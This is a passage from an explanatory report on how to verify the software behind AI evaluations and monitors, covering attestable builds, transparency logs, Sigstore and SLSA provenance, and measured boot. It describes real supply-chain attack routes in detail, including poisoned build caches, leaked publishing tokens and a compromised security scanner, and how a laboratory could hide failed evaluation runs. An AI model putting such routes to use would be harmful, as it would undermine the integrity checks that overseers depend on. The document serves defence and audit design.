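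Finding the right source code was often harder than compiling it. In 41.9% of its failures, Macaron could not identify or reach the source repository. Signed build provenance can help, but it can also point to the wrong version of the code. For version 1.5.2 of the freezegun package, it pointed to the change that started the release process. The package's developers updated the version number in a later change, so Macaron built version 1.5.1. Macaron's makers have since fixed this.

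*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a reproducible package from a verifiable one. To verify a package, an outsider must be able to work out the source version, tools and build instructions from the published file and the records linked to it. In the paper's study of 34,005 packages from PyPI and three other registries, the main obstacle was identifying the source version. Only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in each registry had signed provenance. Benedetti and colleagues had earlier raised the share of reproducible PyPI packages from 12.2% to 98% with small patches to the packaging tools, but they compared copies they had built themselves. PyPI builds are therefore fairly easy to make consistent, but it is harder to work out how maintainers built the files that people already use.

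These results provide little information about the software that does most of the computing in an AI system. Dietrich and White excluded 1,731 releases with compiled components because developers usually build those for one type of machine and neither rebuild tool can handle them. Many AI packages contain such components, written in C++ or in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its graphics processors (GPUs). Solarin and colleagues call native compilation "a structural limit" on verifying packages.

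Lamb (2025), in *free software activities in september 2025*, lists a reproducibility patch for llama.cpp, a popular open-source inference engine (a program that runs trained models). The patch removes one cause of variation but doesn't establish that the whole engine can be reproduced on every kind of GPU. NVIDIA distributes important GPU libraries, such as cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic, only as compiled files, so an outsider can check that a laboratory has the same file as everyone else but cannot rebuild it. The harness for the benchmark with 492 refusals could be made reproducible with modest effort, but outsiders would still have to trust NVIDIA for the layer beneath it.

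### Attestable builds

Hugenroth and colleagues propose attestable builds for software that is hard to reproduce. An attestable build compiles the software once, inside a trusted execution environment, and the hardware signs a statement of the build's inputs and outputs.

The build service starts a new virtual machine from a public image, inside the protected environment. A small supervising program opens a sandbox, a closed-off area within that machine, and the sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions. The supervisor stores a hash of these before any of the instructions run and rejects any later replacement. The build then runs in the sandbox. When it finishes, the supervisor has the hardware sign a single statement containing the measurements of the image, the hash of the source and the hash of the finished program. The signed statement goes into a transparency log, and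 anyone who downloads the program can check it almost instantly without rebuilding anything.

The sandbox is necessary because the hardware attests only to what the virtual machine loaded when it started. Build instructions can contain any code. Without the sandbox, a malicious script could change the stored hash before the hardware signed it.

The prototype took about 42 seconds to start. Building nine small programs and two large ones, the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler, then took 1 hour 34 minutes, 14% longer than the 1 hour 22 minutes needed on an ordinary server. A more heavily protected sandbox raised the time to 2 hours 14 minutes. The small programs included five packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible. None of the source code needed changing, but developers typically had to edit fewer than ten lines of their build settings.

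Attestable builds also suit software whose source is secret, like Orion's. An AI company could let an auditor read the source code of its in-house monitor and record a hash of that code. The company could later show that it had compiled the monitor from the code the auditor read, without publishing any of it.

In return, the user of an attestable build has to trust the chip vendor. A reproducible build needs at least one honest rebuilder, which can be anyone with a suitable machine, whereas an attestable build needs secure hardware and honestly certified keys, which only a few companies can supply. The prototype uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Amazon both runs the data centre and makes the hardware that signs the statement, so the signature gives very little assurance to someone who distrusts Amazon.

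Hugenroth and colleagues knew of no successful attack on Nitro Enclaves, but they suggest this may be because researchers had less access to the hardware. Attackers have broken the integrity of comparable products from other companies. Because the signed statement includes the firmware version, users can reject programs built on a machine with a known flaw, and developers can rebuild them once the flaw is fixed. If an attacker extracted the signing key for a whole processor model, users would have to reject every build from that model.

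Thompson's problem also remains. The public image contains the compiler, so if the compiler is malicious, the hardware will sign an accurate statement about a backdoored program. The researchers recommend making the first image with reproducible builds, starting from as little code as possible.

They also suggest running the same reproducible build on protected hardware from several vendors, such as Intel, AMD and Arm. If the hashes from all three match, the result is sound as long as at least one vendor is honest, and the user does not have to know which one to trust. But this works only for software that is already reproducible, so it would not work for the five Debian packages in their test.

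## Certificate Transparency and Sigstore: public logs that cannot be quietly rewritten

A valid signature does not show that everyone received the same file. A transparency log makes it hard to secretly give one victim a different version, because users accept only files whose hashes are in a public record. Engineers first built such logs for website certificates, after a break-in at a Dutch company in 2011.

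### DigiNotar and the case for publishing certificates

When a browser connects to google.com, the server presents a certificate, which is a statement signed by a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to that site. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities they trust, and an authority on the list can usually vouch for any site. A break-in at one authority therefore endangers everyone, including sites that have never dealt with it.

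DigiNotar was one of these authorities, and it also issued certificates for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the security company Fox-IT, describes how an intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about. By the end of the month, it believed it had contained the intrusion.

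It had missed a certificate that covered Google's sites. Attackers had used this certificate for weeks to intercept traffic between Google and roughly 300,000 users before somebody posted the certificate publicly on 28 August. About 95% of the affected internet addresses were in Iran.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because the intruder had controlled all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's certificate authorities, and DigiNotar generally kept its logs on those same servers. They found signs of tampering in the logs, so the absence of suspicious entries was not evidence that nothing had happened. Nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, and software makers had to remove those authorities from their trusted lists. An outside investigator would face the same problem with an AI laboratory that keeps its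 evaluation records only on its own servers.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the breach led to Certificate Transparency. Authorities now submit certificates to public logs run by several organisations, and each log returns a signed receipt. Browser makers often require receipts from at least two logs, according to a draft from the IETF, the body that sets internet standards. A site's owner can search the logs for the site's name and report any certificate they did not request. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but it is difficult to use one without leaving a public trace.

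### A log with eight entries

Certificate Transparency uses a Merkle tree, a way of combining hashes that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s, because whoever runs an ordinary public database could delete an embarrassing row. Users could detect the deletion by downloading the whole database every day and comparing it with the previous day's copy, but this is impractical with billions of rows.

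A small log might have eight entries, each containing the name, version and hash of one software release. The log's software hashes each entry to get eight leaf hashes, A to H. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that AB is the hash of A followed by B. It repeats this with the new hashes until only one, the root, remains.

```
                 ABCDEFGH  (root)
               /          \
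           ABCD            EFGH
          /    \          /    \
        AB      CD      EF      GH
       /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
      A    B  C    D  E    F  G    H
```

Changing one letter in any entry changes its leaf hash and every hash above it, up to the root. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, calls this signed snapshot a checkpoint.

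Suppose a laboratory has downloaded the harness described in entry 3 and wants to check whether that entry is in the log. It needs an inclusion proof, which *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012), a draft of the standard, defines as the shortest list of extra hashes a reader needs to compute the root. For entry 3, the list is D, AB and EFGH.

1. The laboratory's software hashes its own copy of entry 3 to get C.
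2. It combines C with D to get CD.
3. It combines AB with CD to get ABCD.
4. It combines ABCD with EFGH to get the root, and compares this with the root in the signed checkpoint.

If the two roots match, the entry is in the log. The keeper cannot find three hashes that lead from an altered entry to the same root without breaking the hash function.

The laboratory did not need to see the other seven entries. Each extra hash in a proof doubles the size of the log it can cover, so a proof for a log with n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. That is at most 20 hashes for a million entries and 30 for a billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a billion entries is at most 960 bytes long.

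The laboratory must also be able to check that the log has only grown. Suppose the laboratory saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries and its root was the hash of ABCD and EF. The log now has eight entries, and the keeper supplies a consistency proof containing ABCD, EF and GH.

The laboratory first combines ABCD with EF and gets the old root. Then it combines EF with GH to get EFGH, and ABCD with EFGH to get the new root. Since ABCD and EF lead to both roots, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the keeper had removed entry 2 in the meantime, it could not have found hashes that led to both roots. Consistency proofs also stay short, at about 30 hashes for a billion entries.

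### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest keeper could get around both proofs with a split view, which means maintaining two trees and showing them to different people. Auditors might see a tree where entry 3 contains the hash of the clean harness, while the laboratory sees one where entry 3 contains the hash of a doctored harness. Each tree only ever grows, and each provides valid inclusion and consistency proofs.

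Users can expose a split view by comparing checkpoints, a practice engineers call gossip. If two checkpoints give different roots for the same number of entries, the keeper's signatures on them prove the deception. For the log of packages in the Go programming language, anyone can upload a checkpoint from their computer to Source Spotter, an independent auditing service, which checks it against its own copy of the log. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* showed that it had verified all 50,138,204 entries in that log on 15 February 2026. But gossip works only if users who have seen different histories, or services acting for them, compare checkpoints.

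A witness does the comparison in advance. It stores the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When a log presents a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs the checkpoint only if the old entries are intact. Users reject checkpoints that lack enough witness signatures. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to prove that a log is append-only, but detecting split views takes several.

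The number of dishonest witnesses a log keeper needs to present two conflicting histories depends on the signature threshold. If users require signatures from k of n witnesses, the two histories need at least 2k signatures in total. An honest witness signs only one history, so at least 2k − n witnesses must be dishonest. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of ten, the keeper needs five dishonest witnesses. With a threshold of seven, it needs none, because it can show one history to seven witnesses and the other to another seven.

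Witnesses don't read the entries, so they will co-sign a log full of malicious software as long as nobody has altered or removed an entry. Not reading them also makes witnesses cheap to run and lets one witness serve thousands of logs of very different kinds.

In 2026 witnessing is still mostly at the trial stage. Google's TrustFabric team, which develops much of the software for logs, runs witnesses for development and for staging (the rehearsal before full service), and Transparency.dev describes its production witness as in preparation. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness, both supported until December 2029, and a production witness under construction with no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* also describes a staging witness.

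TrustFabric has also given 15 small dedicated devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, to custodians around the world. The devices' hardware and software are open, and anyone can reproduce the builds. However, Transparency.dev acknowledges that the network depends on TrustFabric's reputation alone and wants more independent organisations to join. For an agreement between rival governments, 15 devices from one American company would provide little more assurance than one device.

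Website certificates are less well protected than entries in newer logs. Browsers accept a log's signed promise to include a certificate. Valsorda notes that users of newer logs instead check an inclusion proof, which shows that the entry is in the log. A proposed redesign, Merkle Tree Certificates, would build the inclusion proof and co-signatures into the certificate.

### From certificates to software

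Cox and Valsorda (2019) proposed a log for Go packages. Go already stored the hash of each package a project used and rejected later downloads that differed, but it had to trust the first download. Google now logs the name, version and hash of every package version its download service has seen. The go command verifies an inclusion proof before it accepts a new package. Package authors don't have to manage keys or do any extra work.

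If someone swaps the file for an existing version, its hash no longer matches the log and the go command rejects it. The log accepts a malicious new version like any other, but the attacker cannot give it to one victim while hiding it from everyone else, so the package's maintainer has a chance to notice.

Sigstore, a project that followed the SolarWinds attack, records who signed software written in many programming languages. Developers are bad at looking after signing keys for years, so Sigstore replaces them with keys that exist for a single release. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* explains the process for Python packages.

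1. A build service, such as GitHub's, gives the build job a token that identifies the source repository and the job.
2. The job generates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the key to that identity.
3. The job signs the package and throws the private key away.
4. The signing event goes into Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof. The proof travels with the package.
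5. The user's software checks the signature, the certificate and the proof, and whether the identity is the expected one.

A thief can no longer steal a key from a developer's laptop and use it for years, but users have to trust Fulcio and the service that issues the tokens. To limit this trust, Sigstore also enters Fulcio's certificates in a separate Certificate Transparency log, and PyPI treats a signed record as verified only if it comes with inclusion proofs from both logs. A false certificate from Fulcio would be visible to the developer whose identity it misused.

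PyPI warns that a valid record shows where a package came from but not whether that source is trustworthy. An attacker who takes over the genuine repository or its build job gets a genuine certificate and a valid log entry, as attackers have since done with several widely used packages. The log also doesn't protect users whose software checks the proofs incorrectly. OSV's *GO-2026-6180* (2026) and *GO-2026-4309* (2026) describe such faults in tools for Go's log and for Sigstore.

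Homebrew, a package manager for Apple computers, adopted Sigstore's signed records in May 2024, followed by PyPI in November 2024 and the Java registry Maven Central in January 2025, according to Sigstore. Witnessing has been slower. Sigstore released a redesigned Rekor in October 2025 and said in *Rekor v2 GA* that built-in witnessing would come "soon". An update in November enabled it in the software. But Sigstore decided to keep the old version as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future, so projects that want the new log have to choose it themselves. Sigstore made this decision because the new version requires changes to users' software, the move to post-quantum cryptography will require more, and it wants to avoid disrupting users twice.

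Binary transparency applies the same idea to the compiled software in devices. A manufacturer logs the hash of each firmware or phone image, and the device or its owner checks that the installed image is in the log. If a government forced the manufacturer to sign a special version for one person's phone, that version would either lack a log entry or have one that the public could see. An early volunteer-run witness network covered logs for Android and for LVFS, which distributes firmware to Linux computers. Apple uses such a log for the servers that run some of its AI features.

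Meiklejohn and colleagues, some of whom maintain Sigstore, propose recording the signature of each published AI model in Rekor, so that everyone who downloads the same version of a model can check that they have identical copies. In July 2025, NVIDIA began using Sigstore to sign the models in its own catalogue. An older signing option at Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, required publishers to manage their own keys, and fewer than 2% of the models there used it.

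Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose that developers build a Merkle tree from their training data and publish the root. A developer could later prove to a court that a book was or was not in the dataset, without revealing the rest. The root alone would not prove that the developer trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. Cryptographic proofs of training exist, but Meiklejohn and colleagues find none that has been efficient enough for practical use on large models.

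### What an entry for an evaluation would contain

Valsorda considers the design of the entry the most important part of setting up a log. An entry needs enough information for people to find the ones that concern them, but everything in it stays public forever. The Go design would nearly be enough for a release of an evaluation harness, whose entry would contain the program's name, version and hash, plus the hashes of its source code and build record, but an audit result needs more information.

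| What the entry contains | What a reader could check later |
|---|---|
| Hash of the harness program | Whether the test used a published release |
| Hash of the model's weights and settings | Whether the deployed model is the tested one |
| Hash of the questions and scoring rules | Whether someone changed them after seeing the replies |
| Hash of the full transcript | Whether someone edited the replies afterwards |
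| Run number and start time | Whether any numbered runs are missing |
| Score, or a hash of it | Whether the announced score is the recorded one |
| Auditor's signature | Who vouches for the result |

Some of these values need disguising. If the laboratory wants to keep its score of 492 out of 500 private for a month, logging only the score's hash is not enough, because anyone could hash all 501 possible scores and see which one matches. The laboratory should append a long random number to the score before hashing it, and reveal both later. Valsorda had a similar problem with a log of email addresses, which attackers can also guess, and solved it with a hash that only the holder of a private key can compute.

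The questions should stay out of the log, particularly if they concern weapons, because nobody can remove them afterwards. The laboratory must therefore keep the originals. If it loses a transcript, outsiders have only a hash and cannot tell whether the laboratory lost the transcript or is withholding bad results.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

People who recommend logs often argue that publicity deters misconduct. A certificate authority that issues false certificates in public risks losing its place on browsers' lists of trusted authorities, on which its business depends. This deterrent works only if someone reads the log. Valsorda writes that transparency logs "are useless without monitoring".

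The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina revoked five within about half an hour. The other seven remained valid for anywhere from nine days to more than three months.

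Fina had entered the certificates in public logs, where Cloudflare could have found them. But more than 18 months passed between the first certificate and 1 September 2025, when someone posted about the problem on Hacker News. Cloudflare's staff then misjudged two reports sent through its security reporting channel. The responsible team began investigating on 3 September, after a third report on a public mailing list.

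Few companies were better placed than Cloudflare to notice unexpected certificates, since it runs certificate logs and offers customers a service that warns them about such certificates. But the service did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare also holds too many certificates for its staff to review every alert by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Because so many alerts were irrelevant, it had left them off for some of its own domains.

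Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. To misuse them, an attacker would have needed the matching private keys, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina, but those of Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not. Fina said it had been testing its systems and typed the wrong addresses. It also said it had kept the private keys in a controlled environment and then destroyed them, which Cloudflare could not verify.

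The log could hardly have deterred Fina, which by its own account had made a mistake. Nobody complained during those 18 months, so Fina had no reason to change its practice. The log was far more useful once people looked at it. Cloudflare had a list of nine certificates 15 minutes after declaring an incident, and by the next morning Fina had revoked every certificate that was still valid. At DigiNotar, by contrast, investigators with 400 disk images never established how many false certificates there were.

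Monitoring is getting easier. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a tool that watches Rekor and alerts developers when their identity is used to sign a package. Anyone with a GitHub repository can run it, though Trail of Bits thinks a hosted service with email alerts would reach more people. GopherWatch already sends such alerts for Go packages.

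Searching a log reliably is harder, because a monitor must either download every entry, which is slow, or trust a search service to leave nothing out. A verifiable index would let the service prove that its results are complete. Transparency.dev's *And that's a wrap!* (2025) describes such indexes as the key piece still missing from Certificate Transparency.

Entries in an evaluation log would also be harder for outsiders to check than certificates. Cloudflare could recognise a false certificate because it knew which ones it had ordered. When a laboratory logs a score of 492, its own staff are best able to tell whether the score is accurate. An outside monitor could notice a missing run number or a harness hash that matches no published release, but checking the score would require the transcript and probably access to the model.

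### What never reaches the log

Cloudflare called the discovery "a lucky one" because Fina did not have to log the certificates. Browsers require receipts from logs, but most programs that look up addresses through 1.1.1.1 do not. If Fina had skipped the logs, those programs would still have accepted the certificates, and no one could have found them by searching the logs. Cloudflare's count of twelve also excludes any certificates that Fina issued without logging.

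A log is close to complete only where users refuse anything missing from it. Go developers get this protection by default because the go command rejects packages without a valid proof. An intruder at a certificate authority today would have to log a false certificate, or obtain false receipts from two logs, before most browsers would accept it.

Nobody refuses an unlogged evaluation in this way, because the laboratory doesn't need anyone to accept a failed run, so it can still log only the best of its ten runs. A regulator could respond by accepting a result only if the laboratory had logged the run, with a number, before starting it, and by requiring a transcript hash for every numbered run. A laboratory that abandoned nine runs would then have nine unexplained entries in the public log. But it could still rehearse on a machine that the regulator doesn't know about, and log an official run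 only when it expects to pass.

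## Ultralytics, LiteLLM and TanStack: what signed build records caught and missed

A log entry for a release contains the file's hash, but a hash does not show how the file was made. Build provenance records this in a signed statement of which source, build service and instructions produced a program. Between December 2024 and May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of three popular open-source projects, two of which are tools for working with AI models. Some of the malicious versions had valid provenance and others had none.

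### What a provenance record contains

One common format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of standards for secure builds. In the format that SLSA defines, the record for version 2.1 of the laboratory's harness could contain:

- the name and hash of the finished package
- the repository and branch that the build started from, and the exact version of the source
- other files that the build downloaded, as far as the build service knows them
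- the identity of the build service, a run number, and the start and finish times

Users have to check that the repository and branch are the ones they expected, because whoever starts a build can choose them. They don't have to check the build service's internal settings, since they already trust the service, including its hardware and staff. The list of files downloaded during the build is "best effort" even at the highest security level.

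The record also leaves out the build cache, the files that a service keeps from earlier runs to save time. Under SLSA, the cache counts as part of the service that users trust. Two of the three attacks involved a poisoned cache.

SLSA's *Build* describes four levels of protection.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the producer built the package, possibly unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building the wrong version |
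| L2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A service that keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

The SolarWinds attackers changed Orion while the server was compiling it, so level 2 would not have helped. The server would have signed a record that named the clean source.

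### How a package index checks the record

On PyPI, a maintainer can register a particular repository and workflow as a Trusted Publisher. The workflow is a script that automatically builds and publishes the software. When it runs, the build service confirms the workflow's identity to PyPI, which issues a short-lived credential. The maintainer no longer needs an API token, a long-lived upload password that a thief could use months later.

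The workflow uses the same identity to sign an attestation through Sigstore. PyPI then compares the identity that signed the file with the one the maintainer registered, as PyPI's *Attestation internals* explains. PyPI's own type of attestation has an empty body and shows only that this publisher intended to publish this file. The signing certificate contains the repository and workflow details.

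The *Attestations style guide* from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, uses "verified" for this check at upload, but the user's computer may check nothing. Trail of Bits, the security company that helped PyPI build the feature, acknowledged in *Attestations* (November 2024) that installers such as pip and uv had no standard way to verify attestations, so users still had to trust PyPI to pass them on honestly. The company called this unacceptable as a permanent state and was working on a plugin for pip.

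### Ultralytics: two releases with attestations and two without

In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for image-recognition models, about five weeks after attestations became the default for most Trusted Publishers. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* explains how staff, volunteers and outside researchers worked out what had happened.

Ultralytics versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had valid attestations, with matching entries in Sigstore's public log. From these, investigators could tell that both versions had come through the project's own workflow and had not been uploaded with a stolen token. The malicious code had therefore either been in the repository already or entered during the build, and further investigation traced it to the build cache.

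Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations, and no activity in the repository could explain their release. The attacker had uploaded them directly with an API token that the workflow could still read. Nobody had revoked the token, which may have been left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing.

The records saved the investigators a lot of work but did not stop any of the four releases. PyPI could have refused the second pair because they lacked the attestations that the project normally published. But PyPI lets projects upload with API tokens as well as Trusted Publishing, which does not work with every build service. After the attack, it began looking at how to deal with tokens that a project no longer seems to need. A stricter rule would still have admitted the first two versions because their records were valid.

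### LiteLLM: an attack that came through a security scanner

LiteLLM gives programmers a single interface to models from many companies. Its makers also offer a gateway that handles all of an organisation's requests to those models, so it is a good place to log and limit how people use AI.

The attack on LiteLLM started in another project, Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. According to Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated workflows in late February 2026, and on 19 March used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions of the scanner. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that anyone who had downloaded certain Trivy images over the next three days might have exposed their build secrets and cloud credentials.

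LiteLLM's developers ran the Trivy scanner in their build pipeline to check their software. PyPI's incident report says the compromised scanner exposed an API token, and malicious versions of LiteLLM then appeared on PyPI. A second package, telnyx, suffered the same kind of attack.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that on 24 March the attacker appears to have bypassed the official build process and uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly. The project's repository was clean. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) notes that the repository had no release or version label matching 1.82.8. Anyone who had looked there for the new version's source would have found nothing.

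As with XZ, a side effect the attacker had not intended exposed the malware. FutureSearch, which makes AI research tools, found it when a bug in the malware crashed an engineer's computer. A plugin in the engineer's code editor had installed version 1.82.8 six minutes after it appeared on PyPI. According to FutureSearch's timeline, the first suspected cause was a runaway loop in Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The engineer then used Claude Code to find the real cause, and FutureSearch emailed PyPI about an hour after the crash.

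PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. During that time, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was latest. The official gateway image was safe because it used a fixed list of package versions.

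Attestations would have helped only if LiteLLM had already been using them. It adopted Trusted Publishing after the attack, so in March a release without an attestation looked normal. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, a post on snarky.ca, describes how users could notice an upload without an attestation if the project normally provides them. An application's lock file lists the exact packages it uses, with their hashes, and Python's new standard format, pylock.toml, can also record who published each one. If the publisher's details disappear when a developer updates the file, something is probably wrong. But someone has to check for that change or write software that does, and installations that always fetch the latest version have no lock file to compare.

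Afterwards LiteLLM's developers compared 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 earlier Docker images with the corresponding source code, and all 40 matched. They also rebuilt their release process with isolated environments, so that a compromised tool in one step is less likely to reach the credentials in another.

That week, scanning for vulnerabilities made LiteLLM less safe because the scanner, which only needed to read the code, also had access to the token that could publish it. Oversight tools often have access that is just as valuable. A monitor may read every request to a model, and an evaluation harness may run beside unreleased weights. Before installing such a tool, a laboratory should decide what the tool needs to reach and block its access to everything else. The harness in the benchmark example has to send questions to the model, but it shouldn't be able to read the key that signs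 the audit log.

### TanStack: 84 malicious versions with valid provenance

TanStack is a family of free JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main JavaScript index. The malware stole credentials and tried to spread to other packages its victims maintained. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), named after the malware campaign, counts more than 170 affected packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral.

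TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) identifies three weak components: a workflow that ran outsiders' code with too much access, a shared build cache, and the identity token that authorises a release. The attacker did not steal an npm password and, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) notes, did not modify the publishing workflow. The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and main branch, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the malware.

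An outside researcher reported the attack publicly at about 19:50, roughly half an hour after the first malicious version appeared. The report listed 14 of the 42 packages. TanStack's developers started to respond ten minutes later, and by about 21:00 they had scanned all 295 of their packages to find the affected ones. They could not remove most of the malicious versions themselves, because npm does not let maintainers remove a package that others depend on. They could only mark the versions as deprecated and wait for npm's staff to delete the files.

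TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and calls itself lucky that the attack was noisy. The malicious code broke the project's tests, so both release runs failed and the normal publishing step never started, but the packages still went out. The developers think a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, not the level 3 that several reports claimed for the packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* attributes the level 3 description to StepSecurity, a company that analysed the attack. Level 2 does not require the build service to isolate builds from one another. Level 3 requires the service to prevent one build from poisoning another's cache and to keep signing secrets out of a build's reach. A service that met those requirements would have blocked this route.

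SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its written requirements support the correction. They also show why the mistake is easy to make. Under SLSA's format, only the identity of the build service is meant to determine the level, so a reader has to look up what that service guarantees. If specialists got it wrong, a regulator reading the provenance of an evaluation harness could too.

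Even at level 3, the misconfigured workflow could still have exposed other credentials, and SLSA does not assess how developers configure their workflows. On GitHub, developers currently reach level 3 by calling a shared workflow that somebody else maintains. SLSA acknowledges that this moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow.

### Comparing the attacks

| Malicious releases | Valid provenance? | Would a clean rebuild from the public source have differed? | Discovery |
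|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Yes | Yes, if the rebuilder avoided the project's cache | PyPI's analysis gives no time or cause |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | No | Yes | PyPI's analysis gives no time or cause |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | No | Yes; the repository had no malicious code | A crash on a user's computer; first report to PyPI after 1 hour 19 minutes |
| TanStack, 84 versions | Yes | Yes | An outside researcher, after about 30 minutes |

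A rebuild would have exposed all of these releases, whereas missing provenance was a possible warning sign for only two of the Ultralytics versions. But Dietrich and White found that automated rebuilds of PyPI packages rarely match exactly, so most legitimate releases would also have failed to match. Someone would have had to examine the differences, as LiteLLM's developers did when they audited their old releases.

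Thousands of computers may also install a popular package before anyone can rebuild it. Debian avoids this by holding new packages back until they pass the test, but PyPI and npm publish immediately. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases newer than, say, three days. This would have protected LiteLLM's users, since PyPI blocked the package within three hours. It would also delay urgent security fixes unless users make an exception for them. If everyone waited, no user's computer would crash on the first day and alert people to a bad release, so the delay is most useful when researchers or rebuilders examine the release during it.

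A laboratory has little reason to install an evaluation harness within minutes of its release. It could wait until two independent rebuilders have confirmed the hash and then record that exact version for the test.

### Origin and harmlessness

In its response to the TanStack attack, SLSA says that provenance records what happened in a build but does not certify that the software is safe, which is much the same point as PyPI's warning about attestations. StepSecurity also said that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended".

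The reply is fair. Provenance still prevents an impostor from passing off a package as the work of a repository they don't control, and it gave the Ultralytics investigators a public record the attacker could not erase. But people who see a green "verified" label on a package page may reasonably think somebody has checked the contents. For an oversight tool, the label answers only part of the second question about the laboratory's harness, whether the program matches its source, because an outsider has to trust the build service's claim that it does.

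SLSA recommends combining provenance with other evidence. Its newer Source Track records whether reviewers approved a change and which accounts were involved. This might have made an attack like the one on XZ harder, though Jia Tan was an official maintainer and could have satisfied some of the rules. Few users have time to check so many records, so SLSA also defines a summary that a verifier signs on their behalf, which requires them to trust the verifier.

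Simple monitoring might have worked better at TanStack than checking provenance. A check that the packages came from the expected builder would have passed, but both release runs had the status "failed", which ordinary provenance tools do not check. SLSA estimates that an alert for any package published during a failed run would have caught the attack within minutes.

### Signed models

Signed AI models are still rare, although NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue. Even a signed model comes with no evidence of what data the publisher trained it on or whether someone interfered with the training.

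Provenance for a model would have to cover the training code, the data and the machines. SLSA's format has room for these, but it only requires a best effort at listing inputs, so a record could omit a dataset and still meet level 3. Outsiders also can't repeat the build and compare the results, which is the check that would have exposed the malicious packages. Retraining a large model would cost far too much, and the result would probably not be identical, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. A company that wants to prove how it trained a model therefore needs evidence from the original training run.

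## Measured boot: how a machine reports what it started

A laboratory that controls its machines can alter a verified harness and make the operating system report any hash. Measured boot therefore starts recording what the machine runs before the operating system loads, and keeps the record in hardware, where the operating system cannot rewrite it.

A computer starts in stages, and each one loads the next.

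1. The processor runs a small program from read-only memory, which the manufacturer fixed when it made the chip.
2. This program loads the firmware, which sets up the memory and devices. On most PCs and servers it follows a standard called UEFI.
3. The firmware loads the bootloader, which finds the operating system.
4. The bootloader loads the kernel.
5. The kernel starts the applications, including the harness.

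Each boot stage controls everything after it. Malicious firmware can alter the kernel while loading it, so a check that begins in the kernel comes too late.

### Refusing code and recording it

In secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next one and stops if no trusted publisher has signed it. Microsoft's *Trusted Launch for Azure virtual machines* explains that a cloud machine with an unsigned image fails to start. Measured boot records the hash of the next stage and runs it whether or not it is signed.

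Secure boot helps owners keep intruders out, but it is weak evidence for someone who distrusts the owner. Owners can usually switch it off or add their own signing keys. Trusted publishers also sign many different programs, some of them faulty. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes a Microsoft-signed module whose flaw let attackers bypass secure boot on any device that trusted the signing key. Measured boot would have recorded the module's hash, but someone would still have had to recognise the hash.

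### The register rule

Many computers keep these records in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), usually a small security chip. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the TPM's registers. It can only submit a hash, which the TPM combines with what is already there:

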